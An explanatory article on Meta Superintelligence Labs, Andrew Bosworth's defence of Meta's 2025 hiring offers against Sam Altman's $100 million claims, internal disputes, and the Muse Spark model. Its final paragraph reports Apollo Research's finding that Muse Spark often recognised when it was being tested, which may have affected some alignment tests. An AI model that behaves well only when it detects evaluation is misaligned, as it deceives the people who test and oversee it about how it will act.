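# Andrew Bosworth on Meta Superintelligence Labs and its 2025 hiring push

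## How Meta Superintelligence Labs began, and Bosworth's place at Meta

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the artificial intelligence organisation of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced it in a memo to staff on 30 June 2025. He put 28-year-old Alexandr Wang, who until that month had run a supplier of AI training data, in charge. In the weeks before the announcement, Meta had been recruiting researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the sums it offered led to a quarrel with OpenAI. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, argued Meta's side on television and in front of staff, and he was still speaking about the lab in 2026.

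### A long-serving executive outside the lab

Bosworth, known as Boz, met Zuckerberg at Harvard, where Bosworth was a teaching assistant in an artificial intelligence course. According to his official Meta biography, *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth*, he joined Facebook in 2006 as roughly its tenth engineer and built the original News Feed, Messenger and Groups. He later ran the advertising products group, whose annual revenue grew from $4 billion to $40 billion over five years. In 2017 he set up the division now called Reality Labs, which makes Quest virtual-reality headsets and Meta's smart glasses. He became chief technology officer in 2022 and continued to run the division. Reality Labs contributed only $370 million of the $47.5 billion in revenue that Meta reported for the second quarter of 2025.

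Although he was chief technology officer, Bosworth did not run Meta's AI work. On 27 May 2025, five weeks before the MSL memo, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, told staff how Meta would organise its AI teams. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) describes the plan and does not mention Bosworth. Connor Hayes headed AI products, including the Meta AI assistant. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel jointly headed AGI Foundations, the unit that built Llama, Meta's family of language models. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that matches people across a wide range of work.) Meta's older research laboratory, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), stayed separate under Rob Fergus, who had just returned from Google to run it.

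The June overhaul then moved all of these teams under Wang. McKay's *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’ with Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang* described the AI units as now reporting directly to Zuckerberg. Mann and Huang's *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, an organisation chart last updated in January 2026, still showed Wang reporting to Zuckerberg, with nearly 30 of the lab's leaders and researchers reporting to Wang. So Bosworth was Wang's colleague and never his superior. In 2026 Meta widened Bosworth's job, and he now also leads a group that spreads AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) through the company's work. In June 2025 he was speaking about a team that other people were hiring and would run, and his title alone does not prove that he had seen the terms of any particular offer.

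### Llama 4 and the Scale AI deal

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 to a poor reception, and critics accused it of publishing misleading benchmark figures, according to Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's memo on Meta's new superintelligence AI effort* (2025). Meta had previewed the largest model, Behemoth, that month as its most powerful yet, but still had not released it by June.

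Frustrated by the reaction to Llama 4, Zuckerberg began personally recruiting about 50 people for a new lab, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Capital Brief's *Meta takes US$15b Scale stake, names CEO to lead superintelligence lab*. He chose Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, to lead the lab.

Wang had started Scale in 2016 with Lucy Guo, when he was a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Scale supplies human labour for AI. Its workers draw a box around each pedestrian in a street photograph, for example, so that a self-driving car's software can learn to recognise pedestrians. More recently they have helped AI companies tune and test language models, and Scale's customers included Meta and its rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*.

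Meta took 49% of Scale, and press accounts give two prices for the stake. The higher one, $14.8 billion, comes from a story The Information published on 10 June, before the deal was final. Reuters repeated the figure in *Meta to pay nearly $15 billion for Scale AI stake* (2025), noting that the story relied on two people familiar with the matter. When the companies announced the deal on 12 June, the figure was $14.3 billion. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, gave a more exact $14.35 billion, which is the best figure to use. It implies that the whole company was worth about $29.3 billion, which fits the "over $29 billion" valuation Scale announced. A price of $14.8 billion would imply more than $30 billion.

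In its accounts for the quarter, Meta recorded $13.79 billion of the purchase as an equity investment. This third figure covers only part of the total consideration, so it does not conflict with the lawyers' number.

The terms explain why many people saw the deal as a very expensive way to hire one man. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, and Meta told investors that it has no significant influence over how Scale operates. Scale distributed the proceeds to its shareholders and to staff whose stock had vested, rather than putting the money into its business. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees would move to Meta. Meta did get a larger commercial relationship with Scale to produce data for AI models, and Wang kept his seat on Scale's board. O'Brien compared the arrangement with earlier ones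 in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon took the leaders of AI start-ups (Inflection, Character.AI and Adept) without formally buying the companies.

Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, pointed out that Wang is not a computer scientist, and that Meta's many AI researchers with doctorates might not take well to working under him. But Zuckerberg called him "the most impressive founder of his generation" in the memo.

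### Failed bids and further hires

Zuckerberg also pursued companies other than Scale. Earlier in 2025 Meta had tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. Investors had reportedly valued it at $32 billion that April. Meta also tried to recruit Sutskever, and he turned down both approaches, according to CNBC's sources, as summarised by Hemmadi (2025) in *Meta tried to buy Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence, now hiring its CEO*. Zuckerberg also held talks about buying Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Those talks broke down over price and strategy. Most of what is known about these approaches comes from anonymous sources, so the details are less certain than those of the Scale deal, which lawyers and accountants documented.

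After failing to acquire Safe Superintelligence, Meta tried to hire its chief executive, Daniel Gross, who had co-founded the company with Sutskever. Gross also ran a venture capital fund with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. Meta discussed hiring both men and buying out their fund. Friedman had already sat on an advisory group at Meta for a year and was a long-standing investor in Scale. He had joined Meta by the time of the 30 June memo. The memo does not mention Gross because he joined a few days later. Sutskever announced Gross's departure from Safe Superintelligence on 3 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Safe Superintelligence CEO Daniel Gross joins Meta’s new AI lab* (2025).

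Researchers were joining Meta in the same weeks. On 26 June Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's office in Zurich, said they were leaving for Meta. Fortune covered the move in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025). The next day Meta signed four more people from OpenAI, according to Gurman and Wagner's *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (2025).

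### The memo of 30 June 2025

Zuckerberg's memo, which Fortune printed in full, gave the new organisation its name and its contents. MSL took in the teams that built Meta's existing models, the AI product teams and FAIR. To these Zuckerberg added a new lab for the next generation of models, which Meta later called TBD Lab. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of MSL. Friedman was to "partner" with him in leading it, with charge of AI products and applied research. Reporters often describe the two as co-leaders, though Wang held the higher post. (Meta rearranged the groups again in August.)

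Meta planned to keep developing its existing Llama models. Zuckerberg said he was excited about Llama 4.1 and 4.2, and that the Llama models powered an assistant with more than a billion monthly users. Meanwhile, a small founding group would start on new models to "get to the frontier in the next year or so". With this goal, Zuckerberg was conceding that Meta was not yet at the level of the most capable models in existence. MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

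He then named eleven researchers who had joined or were about to.

| Researcher | Came from | Work that Zuckerberg credited |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Training models to reason in steps; the o-series models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode; o4-mini |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o's image generation |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and others |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3; led a post-training group |
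| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1; led the perception team |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, o3; led work on synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Technical lead for Gemini's main training; reasoning in Gemini 2.5 |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Running trained models efficiently; earlier, 11 years at Meta |
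| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, a voice AI start-up | Technical lead for its assistant, Maya |

Seven of the eleven came from OpenAI, which helps explain why people there complained loudest about Meta's offers. Eight had worked on reasoning models, which go through a problem step by step before answering, and Meta had not yet released one. The list leaves out the three researchers from Zurich, so Meta had already persuaded more than eleven people to join.

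Zuckerberg gave several reasons why Meta could succeed. Its advertising business could pay for far more computing power than a smaller lab could afford. Fortune put Meta's planned spending on data centres for the year at $64 billion to $72 billion, compared with $28 billion of capital spending in 2023. The Scale AI stake cost about a fifth of that planned spending. Zuckerberg also cited Meta's experience with products that reach billions of people, a company structure that let it act boldly (he controls a majority of the votes), and its lead in AI glasses. Bosworth's division, Reality Labs, develops the glasses, so it had a part in the plan even though Zuckerberg never mentioned Bosworth.

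The stated goal was "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence has no agreed formal definition, but Goldman gave the usual sense, an intelligence that vastly surpasses people in virtually every field, including scientific creativity and social skill. AGI requires only human-level ability, although companies use both words loosely and O'Brien treated them as the same ambition. Nobody had built a superintelligent system in June 2025, and Zuckerberg wrote only that developing one was "coming into sight".

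He did not explain what "personal" added. Gizmodo's *Mark Zuckerberg Already Knows Your Life* took it to mean an AI that anticipates its user's needs, manages their schedule and guides their decisions, and raised concerns about how much Meta already knew about people. Meta has come to use "personal superintelligence" for a very capable AI that knows its user and helps them pursue their own aims. On that reading, "personal" describes who the AI is for and does not specify how capable it must be to count as superintelligence.

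### When Bosworth spoke about the lab

Bosworth's two best-known statements, of 20 and 26 June 2025, came before the memo. Wang's move to Meta and the talk of a superintelligence team were already public, but MSL had no official name, and Meta had not published a list of its members. Bosworth was defending a hiring campaign still under way. The list below covers the main occasions. One entry is based on other people's accounts of his position and does not quote him.

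- 20 June 2025 (public): in a television interview on CNBC, Bosworth discussed the market for AI researchers and OpenAI's response to Meta's offers.
- 26 June 2025 (leaked): at a company-wide staff meeting he said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "being dishonest" about signing bonuses of $100 million. The Verge obtained the remarks, and Shibu (2025), in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*, summarised them the next day.
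- January 2026 (public): at a press briefing in Davos he reported on the first models that the new lab had delivered inside Meta.
- By March 2026 (attributed): NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* repeated an account from the New York Times in which Wang was at odds with Bosworth and Cox.
- July 2026 (his own account): he explained why Meta had needed to rebuild its AI work.

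## The June 2025 dispute over $100 million offers

### Altman's claim

Sam Altman made the $100 million figure public on 17 June 2025, on his brother Jack's podcast, *Uncapped*. He said Meta had started making "giant offers to a lot of people on our team". He described them as "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp [total compensation] per year", according to Abdullahi (2025), in *Altman Slams Meta Over ‘Crazy’ $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers*. He said he was happy that "none of our best people" had accepted, "at least so far". CNN (2025) transcribed the phrase as "like $100 million signing bonuses", which sounds more like a rough figure than a contract term.

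Altman named nobody who had received an offer. He was also vague about the yearly sum, and BBC's *OpenAI boss* noted that he did not say whether he meant wages or stock. Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Trying to Poach OpenAI Employees With ‘Giant’ $100 Million Offers* cited an estimate from the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi that the average OpenAI employee earned $1.13 million a year, so a $100 million bonus would equal about 88 years of that average pay.

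He also criticized Meta for recruiting people with guaranteed upfront pay rather than with the work and the mission, and said he did not think this would create a good culture.

### Bosworth's two replies

Bosworth responded three days later in a CNBC television interview and did not deny that Meta was offering enormous sums. He said the market was setting the rate, and that the small pool of people who had committed to AI when the technology was still unproven had earned the pay they could now command. He expected the high pay to draw other people into the field, which would change pay levels within a couple of years. He also said Altman had not mentioned that OpenAI was making counter-offers to the people Meta approached. CNBC used that claim as the headline of its report, *Meta CTO Bosworth says OpenAI countered lucrative job offers* (2025).

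He was blunter on 26 June, when someone at a company-wide staff meeting asked about the bonuses. Digitpatrox's *Meta says it’s winning the talent war with OpenAI* reproduces The Verge's report of the leaked remarks. "Sam is just being dishonest here," Bosworth said. "He's suggesting that we're doing this for every single person." He told staff the market was hot, but "not that hot". He said the large offers were for "a very, very small number of people" in senior leadership roles on the new team, and the money was "not [a] sign-on bonus" but "all these different things". He also said Altman was exaggerating because Meta was successfully hiring from OpenAI, and that more hires were coming.

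Many people in the audience were new engineers who had joined Meta on ordinary terms and were still in its onboarding programme. Bosworth told them they hadn't "screwed up" by joining when they did. "Comp is right where it should be," he said.

The magazine Wired published a harsher version of the same answer, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler compared with The Verge's. The Verge's quotation ends at "It's not that hot", but in Wired's, Bosworth continues, "Okay? So it's just a lie." Both versions include the line about the hot market, the phrase "all these different things" and the complaint about counter-offers, so they almost certainly come from the same meeting. Siegler had at first emphasized that Bosworth called Altman dishonest without calling him a liar, but Wired's fuller quotation removed that distinction.

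### How many people received such offers

In the published quotations, Altman said that Meta was making these offers to "a lot of people on our team", not to "every single person". Bosworth's word was "suggesting", so he was objecting to an impression he thought Altman had given, and the claim he called a lie was stronger than the one Altman had made. Siegler noticed that denying that everyone gets such an offer implies that some people do. The Decoder's *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives* (2025) interpreted Bosworth's remarks the same way.

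Both men could have had roughly the same number in mind when one said "a lot" and the other said "a very, very small number." The best available count comes from Wired, whose sources were familiar with the negotiations and said OpenAI staff had received ten or more very large offers, as iPhone in Canada's *Meta Offering ‘Eye-Watering’ Pay to Lure OpenAI’s Best Minds* (2025) relayed at the start of July. Ten people are a tiny share of OpenAI's employees, but they are a lot to lose if they are among those a research chief most needs to keep.

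By August, Altman was describing the market much as Bosworth had. He told CNBC that it was "crazy intense comp for a very small number of people right now" (Fortune, 2025). He said companies were betting that a few ideas still separated them from superintelligence and that a "medium-sized handful" of people could find them.

Most people Meta approached stood to gain far less than $100 million. *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*, a feature from The Verge, describes an engineer who decided not to pursue a job when the gain would have been a few hundred thousand dollars. That fits Bosworth's account of a hot market with a few extreme cases at the top.

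Bosworth's claim that the extreme cases were all senior leaders is weaker. One of the largest packages reported that summer went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a University of Washington programme and worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) says Meta recruited him as a researcher. News of the deal came weeks after the staff meeting, so it doesn't prove Bosworth was wrong in June. But either Meta soon extended such offers beyond leadership roles, or Bosworth was using "leadership" broadly.

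### Whether the money was a signing bonus

A signing bonus is money a company pays someone for joining, separate from salary and from stock earned over several years. Taken literally, Altman's sentence describes a $100 million bonus on top of more than $100 million a year, which comes to over $200 million in the first year and over $500 million across four years.

The top offers to OpenAI staff that Wired reported at the start of July were smaller. They were worth up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The reported deals for two named recruits provide a rough check. The New York Times reported that Deitke's was worth $250 million over four years, with perhaps $100 million in the first. Bloomberg reported a $200 million package for Ruoming Pang, who had run the team building Apple's foundation models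 (the large general-purpose models that AI products are built on). *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that only Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was paid on that scale at Apple.

| Package | Total | Average per year | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's words, taken literally | Over $500 million in four years | Over $125 million | Over $200 million |
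| Top offers to OpenAI staff (Wired) | Up to $300 million in four years | Up to $75 million | Over $100 million |
| Matt Deitke (New York Times) | $250 million in four years | $62.5 million | Up to $100 million |
| Ruoming Pang (Bloomberg) | $200 million over "several years" | Unknown | Unknown |

All the reported figures come from unnamed sources. Meta disputed the $300 million figure but published none of its own. In August, Fortune mentioned a reported offer of more than $1 billion, so packages as large as Altman literally claimed may have existed later in the summer. But that was one offer, and its size doesn't show how much of the money was a bonus.

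Siegler doubted that even Meta would pay one employee more than $100 million every year, so he thought Altman probably meant that the bonus and first year's pay together came to more than $100 million. If so, Altman's figure matches Wired's, and the dispute is only over what to call it.

Stock in Meta's top offers was easy to mistake for a signing bonus because of how it vested. At most technology companies, new employees receive their stock in portions over several years and give up the rest if they leave early. Wired's sources said that the first year's stock in Meta's top offers vested immediately. A researcher who accepted $300 million over four years, with $100 million of it in the first, would have to stay to collect the remaining $200 million, which would average about $67 million a year. The first $100 million would arrive much sooner and carry far less risk, so the researcher might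 see it as a signing bonus even if most of it was stock under the contract.

Some of the money may also have been an ordinary sign-on bonus. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a later DeepLearning.AI article, says the offers included large cash bonuses and payments to replace stock that recruits gave up by leaving their old employers. Companies commonly make both kinds of payment when someone joins. This fits Bosworth's "all these different things" quite well but makes his flat denial of a sign-on bonus look too strong. Nobody has published a breakdown showing $100 million in cash for signing.

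Lucas Beyer, one of the three recruits from Zurich, gave the only first-hand denial. "No, we did not get 100M sign-on, that's fake news," he wrote on X on 26 June. Shibu took him to be speaking for all three. Beyer didn't say what Meta was paying them, and he had no obvious way of knowing what it had offered everyone else.

Altman was probably about right on how much the best offers paid in their first year, but he was probably wrong to call it all a signing bonus. Bosworth corrected that term but gave no figures that would have let his audience judge the size of the offers.

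### Whether OpenAI made counter-offers

Bosworth made this accusation both times, and OpenAI executives later supplied most of the evidence for it. At the end of June, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, sent staff a memo, later obtained by Wired. He compared the loss of colleagues to a break-in at home and said the leadership was "not sitting idly by". According to Ticong (2025), in *‘Not Sitting Idly By’*, he and Altman were talking "around the clock" with people who held offers, and the company was recalibrating pay.

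Altman also wrote to staff, shortly after Zuckerberg announced the new lab. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive*, reports that Altman hinted at a review of researchers' pay, which he wanted to do "fairly and not just for people who Meta happened to target". In August he announced a "special one-time award" for about a third of OpenAI's workforce, citing "movement in the market". Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*, writes that key researchers were to get several million dollars each and engineers smaller amounts, paid over two years.

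The August award was not strictly a counter-offer, since people could receive it without an outside offer. Chen's memo is better evidence of counter-offers. It describes executives negotiating day and night with people who held outside offers while also revising pay, so they were very likely improving terms for at least some of them. But the memo came a week after Bosworth's CNBC interview, and it doesn't establish what OpenAI had done by the time of the interview.

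Meta seems to have expected OpenAI to make counteroffers. The Decoder (2025) reported a complaint from Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI's head of recruiting, that Meta's offers expired within hours and left people little time to talk to their managers. He called this "unethical", then withdrew the word. One obvious use for such a deadline is to get an answer before OpenAI can make a counteroffer.

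Bosworth's claim that Altman was countering "all these offers" still went further than the evidence. There is also no sign that OpenAI matched Meta's sums. *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Chen, in a podcast interview that December, suggested OpenAI kept people more through their belief in its direction than by matching Meta dollar for dollar. An awards scheme worth a few million dollars per researcher is also far less than $300 million.

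### Whether OpenAI's best people stayed

Altman's qualification "at least so far" proved important. On 17 June no well-known OpenAI researcher had publicly left for the new team. News of the three Zurich departures broke on 25 June, and news of Trapit Bansal's followed the next day. Gurman and Wagner reported that Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren signed with Meta on 27 June, which brought the total to eight people in three days. On 30 June, Fortune (2025) judged that Altman's account of Meta's failure was at least partly incorrect.

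Altman then changed the claim, telling staff in his message that Meta had hired some "great people" but had missed its "top people" and "had to go quite far down their list". Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg did keep a "literal list" of targets, but nobody outside Meta has published it, so there's no way to check how far down he went.

Chen gave the most specific evidence in Altman's favour. He said in December that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports and that all of them had refused. He was describing the period before Meta had hired anyone from OpenAI, so his account is consistent with Altman's remark on the podcast, but as an executive he had a reason to tell it that way. Allwork.Space's *Meta Offers OpenAI Engineers $100 Million to Jump Ship* (2025) names two people who reportedly turned Meta down, Noam Brown of OpenAI and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu's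 refusal has no bearing on whether OpenAI kept its own staff.

But three of those who left had led teams at OpenAI, including Ren, whose group did post-training (the work that makes a model useful and well behaved after its main training run). Cheng Lu, an engineer still at OpenAI, called the departures a "huge loss" in a post he later deleted, and said he was disappointed that the leadership had not kept those employees. Altman could still defend his original sentence, because "best" is a vague word. By the time Bosworth spoke to staff, though, Meta was plainly succeeding in hiring from OpenAI, and Bosworth's account of this was more accurate than Altman's.

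### The market argument and its critics

Bosworth's defence on CNBC was partly that few people know how to build the most capable models (Roytburg cites industry estimates of fewer than 1,000 worldwide) and several rich companies want to hire them, so their pay is high. High pay should then attract more people to the field, which would bring pay down.

The first half is sound but incomplete, because "the market is setting the rate" makes Meta sound like a bystander. Axios wrote that Zuckerberg himself had "dramatically reset the market" with his hiring. Meta was one of the largest buyers in a very small market, and it could choose how high to bid. If OpenAI was bidding too, as Bosworth said, Meta wasn't setting the price alone. Even so, Meta's opening offers were high enough to force OpenAI to respond.

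The second half is a forecast, and the couple of years Bosworth allowed have not yet passed. One reason to doubt it is that, although people can learn machine learning at a university, experience of training the largest models comes mostly from working at one of the few companies that can afford to do it. High pay may bring many newcomers into the field without quickly producing more people who have that experience. In the short run, it mostly moved people already in the field between companies. Rivals hired from Meta and from one another, and *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* says this pushed pay to unprecedented levels.

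Altman's objection was about motive. He told staff that missionaries would beat mercenaries and predicted that Meta's approach would cause "very deep cultural problems". The objection has some merit, because a researcher who joins mainly for the money has a reason to leave when someone offers more, and stock that vests at once gives little reason to stay. Chen said he had not heard anyone predict that Meta would reach AGI first, even among people with offers from the company, so for them the pay had to make up for some doubt about the project.

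But the two types are less distinct than Altman made them out to be. In the same message he told his staff that OpenAI's stock had "much more upside" than Meta's, which is a financial appeal, and five weeks later he announced bonuses. People can want both to work on superintelligence and to be paid a great deal for it, so taking a large offer is poor evidence of which motive came first.

The offers' effect on existing Meta staff is harder for Bosworth to defend. A commentator quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) accepted that a famous recruit can attract others, as a star quarterback does for a football team. But she warned that public bidding for stars can also leave existing staff feeling undervalued, and that Meta might start losing people. Arguing that the market sets pay offers them little comfort, because it implies that their own lower pay is also what they are worth. Bosworth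 made this argument when he told the new engineers that their pay was "right where it should be", and they laughed and clapped. But they had just accepted their offers, and the people with the most cause for resentment were the researchers who had spent years on Meta's models and would now work alongside the new recruits.

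## Disagreement inside Meta and the lab's first models

### The New York Times report of December 2025

On 10 December 2025 the New York Times described friction between Wang's team and Meta's long-serving executives. Unnamed sources told the paper that Bosworth and Cox wanted Wang to train Meta's new model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve the company's feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google before turning to products. Keegan and Molla, in *Reports*, summarised the story the same day. So did Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025), which mentions that Wang had privately told people that autumn that he disagreed with both men.

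None of this is in Bosworth's own words. If the sources heard about the argument from Wang or his team, the description of Bosworth's position may come from people who opposed it. TBD Lab worked in a separate space beside Zuckerberg's office, and its researchers reportedly thought many Meta executives cared only about social media.

Bosworth came closest to replying seven months later, when Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, asked him why Meta had no leading model yet. In his answer he said of Wang, "I've loved working with him and learned a lot from him already." The remark doesn't settle whether the Times was right, because people can enjoy working together and still disagree about training data. In the same interview he called having a state-of-the-art model "super important" but argued that a model alone does not win. That position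 is milder than the one the sources attributed to him, though he may have changed his mind.

The Times also reported that Meta had asked Bosworth to take $2 billion out of the proposed 2026 budget for Reality Labs and give it to Wang's team. Meta disputed this, according to Slashdot, but Keegan and Molla reported only that Meta said the budget was not final.

Reality Labs was under pressure. A week earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that executives were considering cuts of up to 30% to the metaverse group, which makes Quest headsets and the virtual world Horizon Worlds. Meta confirmed a reduction but said it expected the savings to stay inside Reality Labs and go to AI glasses and other wearables. In January, Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Jobs at Company’s Reality Labs Division* (2026) described the same shift from virtual reality to wearables. Both accounts could be true if Meta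 shrank the division's total budget and also moved some of what remained from headsets to glasses. But nobody has published figures showing that $2 billion went from Bosworth's division to Wang's.

### Products first or models first

The case for starting with products is mostly financial. Billions of people use Meta's apps, so even a small improvement in how it chooses posts and ads earns money quickly. Meta also has Instagram and Facebook data that its rivals lack, though several of them already had better general models. Meta could use those models instead of building its own, an option it was already exploring in August 2025, according to a New York Times report relayed by PC Gamer. An analyst interviewed by Fortune (2025) that month liked Meta's prospects because the company depended less on research than on using AI to attract more daily users and thereby increase revenue.

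Bosworth's remarks at an Axios event in Davos in January 2026 support this case. He said that each new generation of models brought smaller improvements for everyday questions, but that specialised uses such as legal analysis, health diagnostics and personalisation were still gaining a lot, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI lab ships first models internally after six months*. If he was right, many of Meta's users would barely notice a better general model but might notice a more personal one. However, he was explaining why he expected the industry's huge investments to pay off, and did not mention feeds or advertising.

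The argument for building models first is that a strong general model can later serve many products, while a model built around feeds and ads would probably not become good at reasoning or coding. Meta had fallen far behind in both. Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester told Fortune that Meta was focused on building "the best and most powerful AI models, period" and was lagging its competitors.

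Asking Meta's new hires to improve advertising would also have given them a reason to leave. In September 2025 Zuckerberg described TBD Lab as "a group science project" and said he gave it no deadlines because nobody knows how long research will take. He said its members "all want to be at the frontier" (Fortune, 2025).

Wang's plan to catch up with rivals before turning to products made sense in 2025, because Meta's models were far behind and its advertising business was strong enough to pay for a year or two of research. The weakness of the plan is that rivals keep improving, so Meta could keep trying to catch up and never get to the products. Meta ended up doing something close to what Wang wanted, but with only a short gap between the research and the products. Its first new model was a general one, and Meta put it into its AI assistant on the day of release.

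### What Bosworth reported from Davos

On 21 January 2026, at a press briefing during the World Economic Forum in Davos, Bosworth said that MSL had delivered its first important models inside Meta that month. Dastin quoted him in *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month* as calling them "very good" and saying the team was "basically six months into the work, not quite even". MSL was then almost seven months old, though some of its researchers had arrived after it was announced. Bosworth did not name the models. The press had reported in December that Meta was working on a text model called Avocado and an image and video model called Mango.

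He was just as positive in an interview with the reporter Alex Heath, calling the new model "really good", but he was more critical of the past, saying that Llama 4 "wasn't amazing at anything" (Gairola, 2026, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'*). According to Heath, Meta planned to release the new model in the first half of the year and had not decided whether to let people download it.

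Bosworth also told the briefing that the technology was unfinished, and that there is "a tremendous amount of work to do post-training". A language model's main training run teaches it to predict text, using a huge amount of writing and other data. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, have it attempt many tasks, and adjust it to favour the attempts that people or automatic checks score highly. They use the same methods to teach it to use software tools and refuse dangerous requests. Much of a reasoning model's skill comes from this stage, so a promising model can still turn out better or worse than its developers expect.

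That makes an internal delivery weak evidence of quality. Meta's employees could try the model, but Bosworth gave no test scores and nobody outside the company could check his opinion. Meta's record was another reason for caution. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, recalls that Meta had boosted Llama 4's published scores by testing special versions it never released, and later admitted doing so.

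Six months is also less remarkable if the team used existing models. Bloomberg reported in December that TBD Lab was training Avocado partly by distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another. Keegan and Molla list the source models as Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### The "tremendously chaotic year"

Bosworth called 2025 a "tremendously chaotic year" for building the lab and its infrastructure and obtaining electricity. He said the big bets Meta had made that year were starting to produce results. There had been plenty of upheaval in staffing too, though Dastin's report does not include any comment from him about it.

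In August 2025, less than two months after the memo, Meta split MSL into four groups. Wang ran TBD Lab, FAIR continued as the research group, Friedman and Gross led products and applied research, and Aparna Ramani led infrastructure. It was Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months, according to a count by The Information cited in Capital Brief. Mimansa Jaiswal, a Meta research scientist, joked on X, "One more reorg and everything will be fixed." Meta was also discussing shrinking its AI division, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had paused hiring there.

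*Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* names Ethan Knight and Avi Verma among the new recruits who left early. These exits came within weeks, despite the very large pay offers, though a few departures are not surprising in a large hiring campaign.

In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL, saying it wanted to reduce bureaucracy. The Blaze notes that TBD Lab lost none. The cuts therefore fell on the older research, product and infrastructure teams, which makes the resentment the Times described in December easier to understand.

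Yann LeCun, who had set up FAIR in 2013 and was Meta's chief AI scientist, left the following month to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He later called Wang "young" and "inexperienced" and suggested that Wang did not fully understand how the best research teams work. Gairola also cites reports that Wang felt "suffocated" by Zuckerberg's close supervision. If so, Wang's difficulties at Meta went beyond his disagreement with Bosworth and Cox.

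### How the models turned out

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, after a delay that the New York Times had reported in March. Meta's shares rose 6.5%, although Peers, in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*, pointed out that the whole market was up strongly that day. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model and its first major model that outsiders could not download. It was very probably the model Bosworth had praised in January, since Heath had described that one as the first after the overhaul.

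Meta's own results were competitive. Kahn reports that Muse Spark scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark beat its main rivals on HealthBench Hard, a health test, with 42.8%. Meta acknowledged that the model was weaker at coding and long autonomous tasks.

Independent test results mostly supported this. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the model 52 points on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That put it behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 when it came out. Muse Spark did less well on realistic work tasks, with a rating of 1,427 against 1,676 for GPT-5.4. "Very good" was a fair description of the model that eventually appeared, though Bosworth had offered no evidence for it in January.

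Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Meta found early signs that this recognition affected a small number of its alignment tests, but decided that it was not a reason to delay the release.

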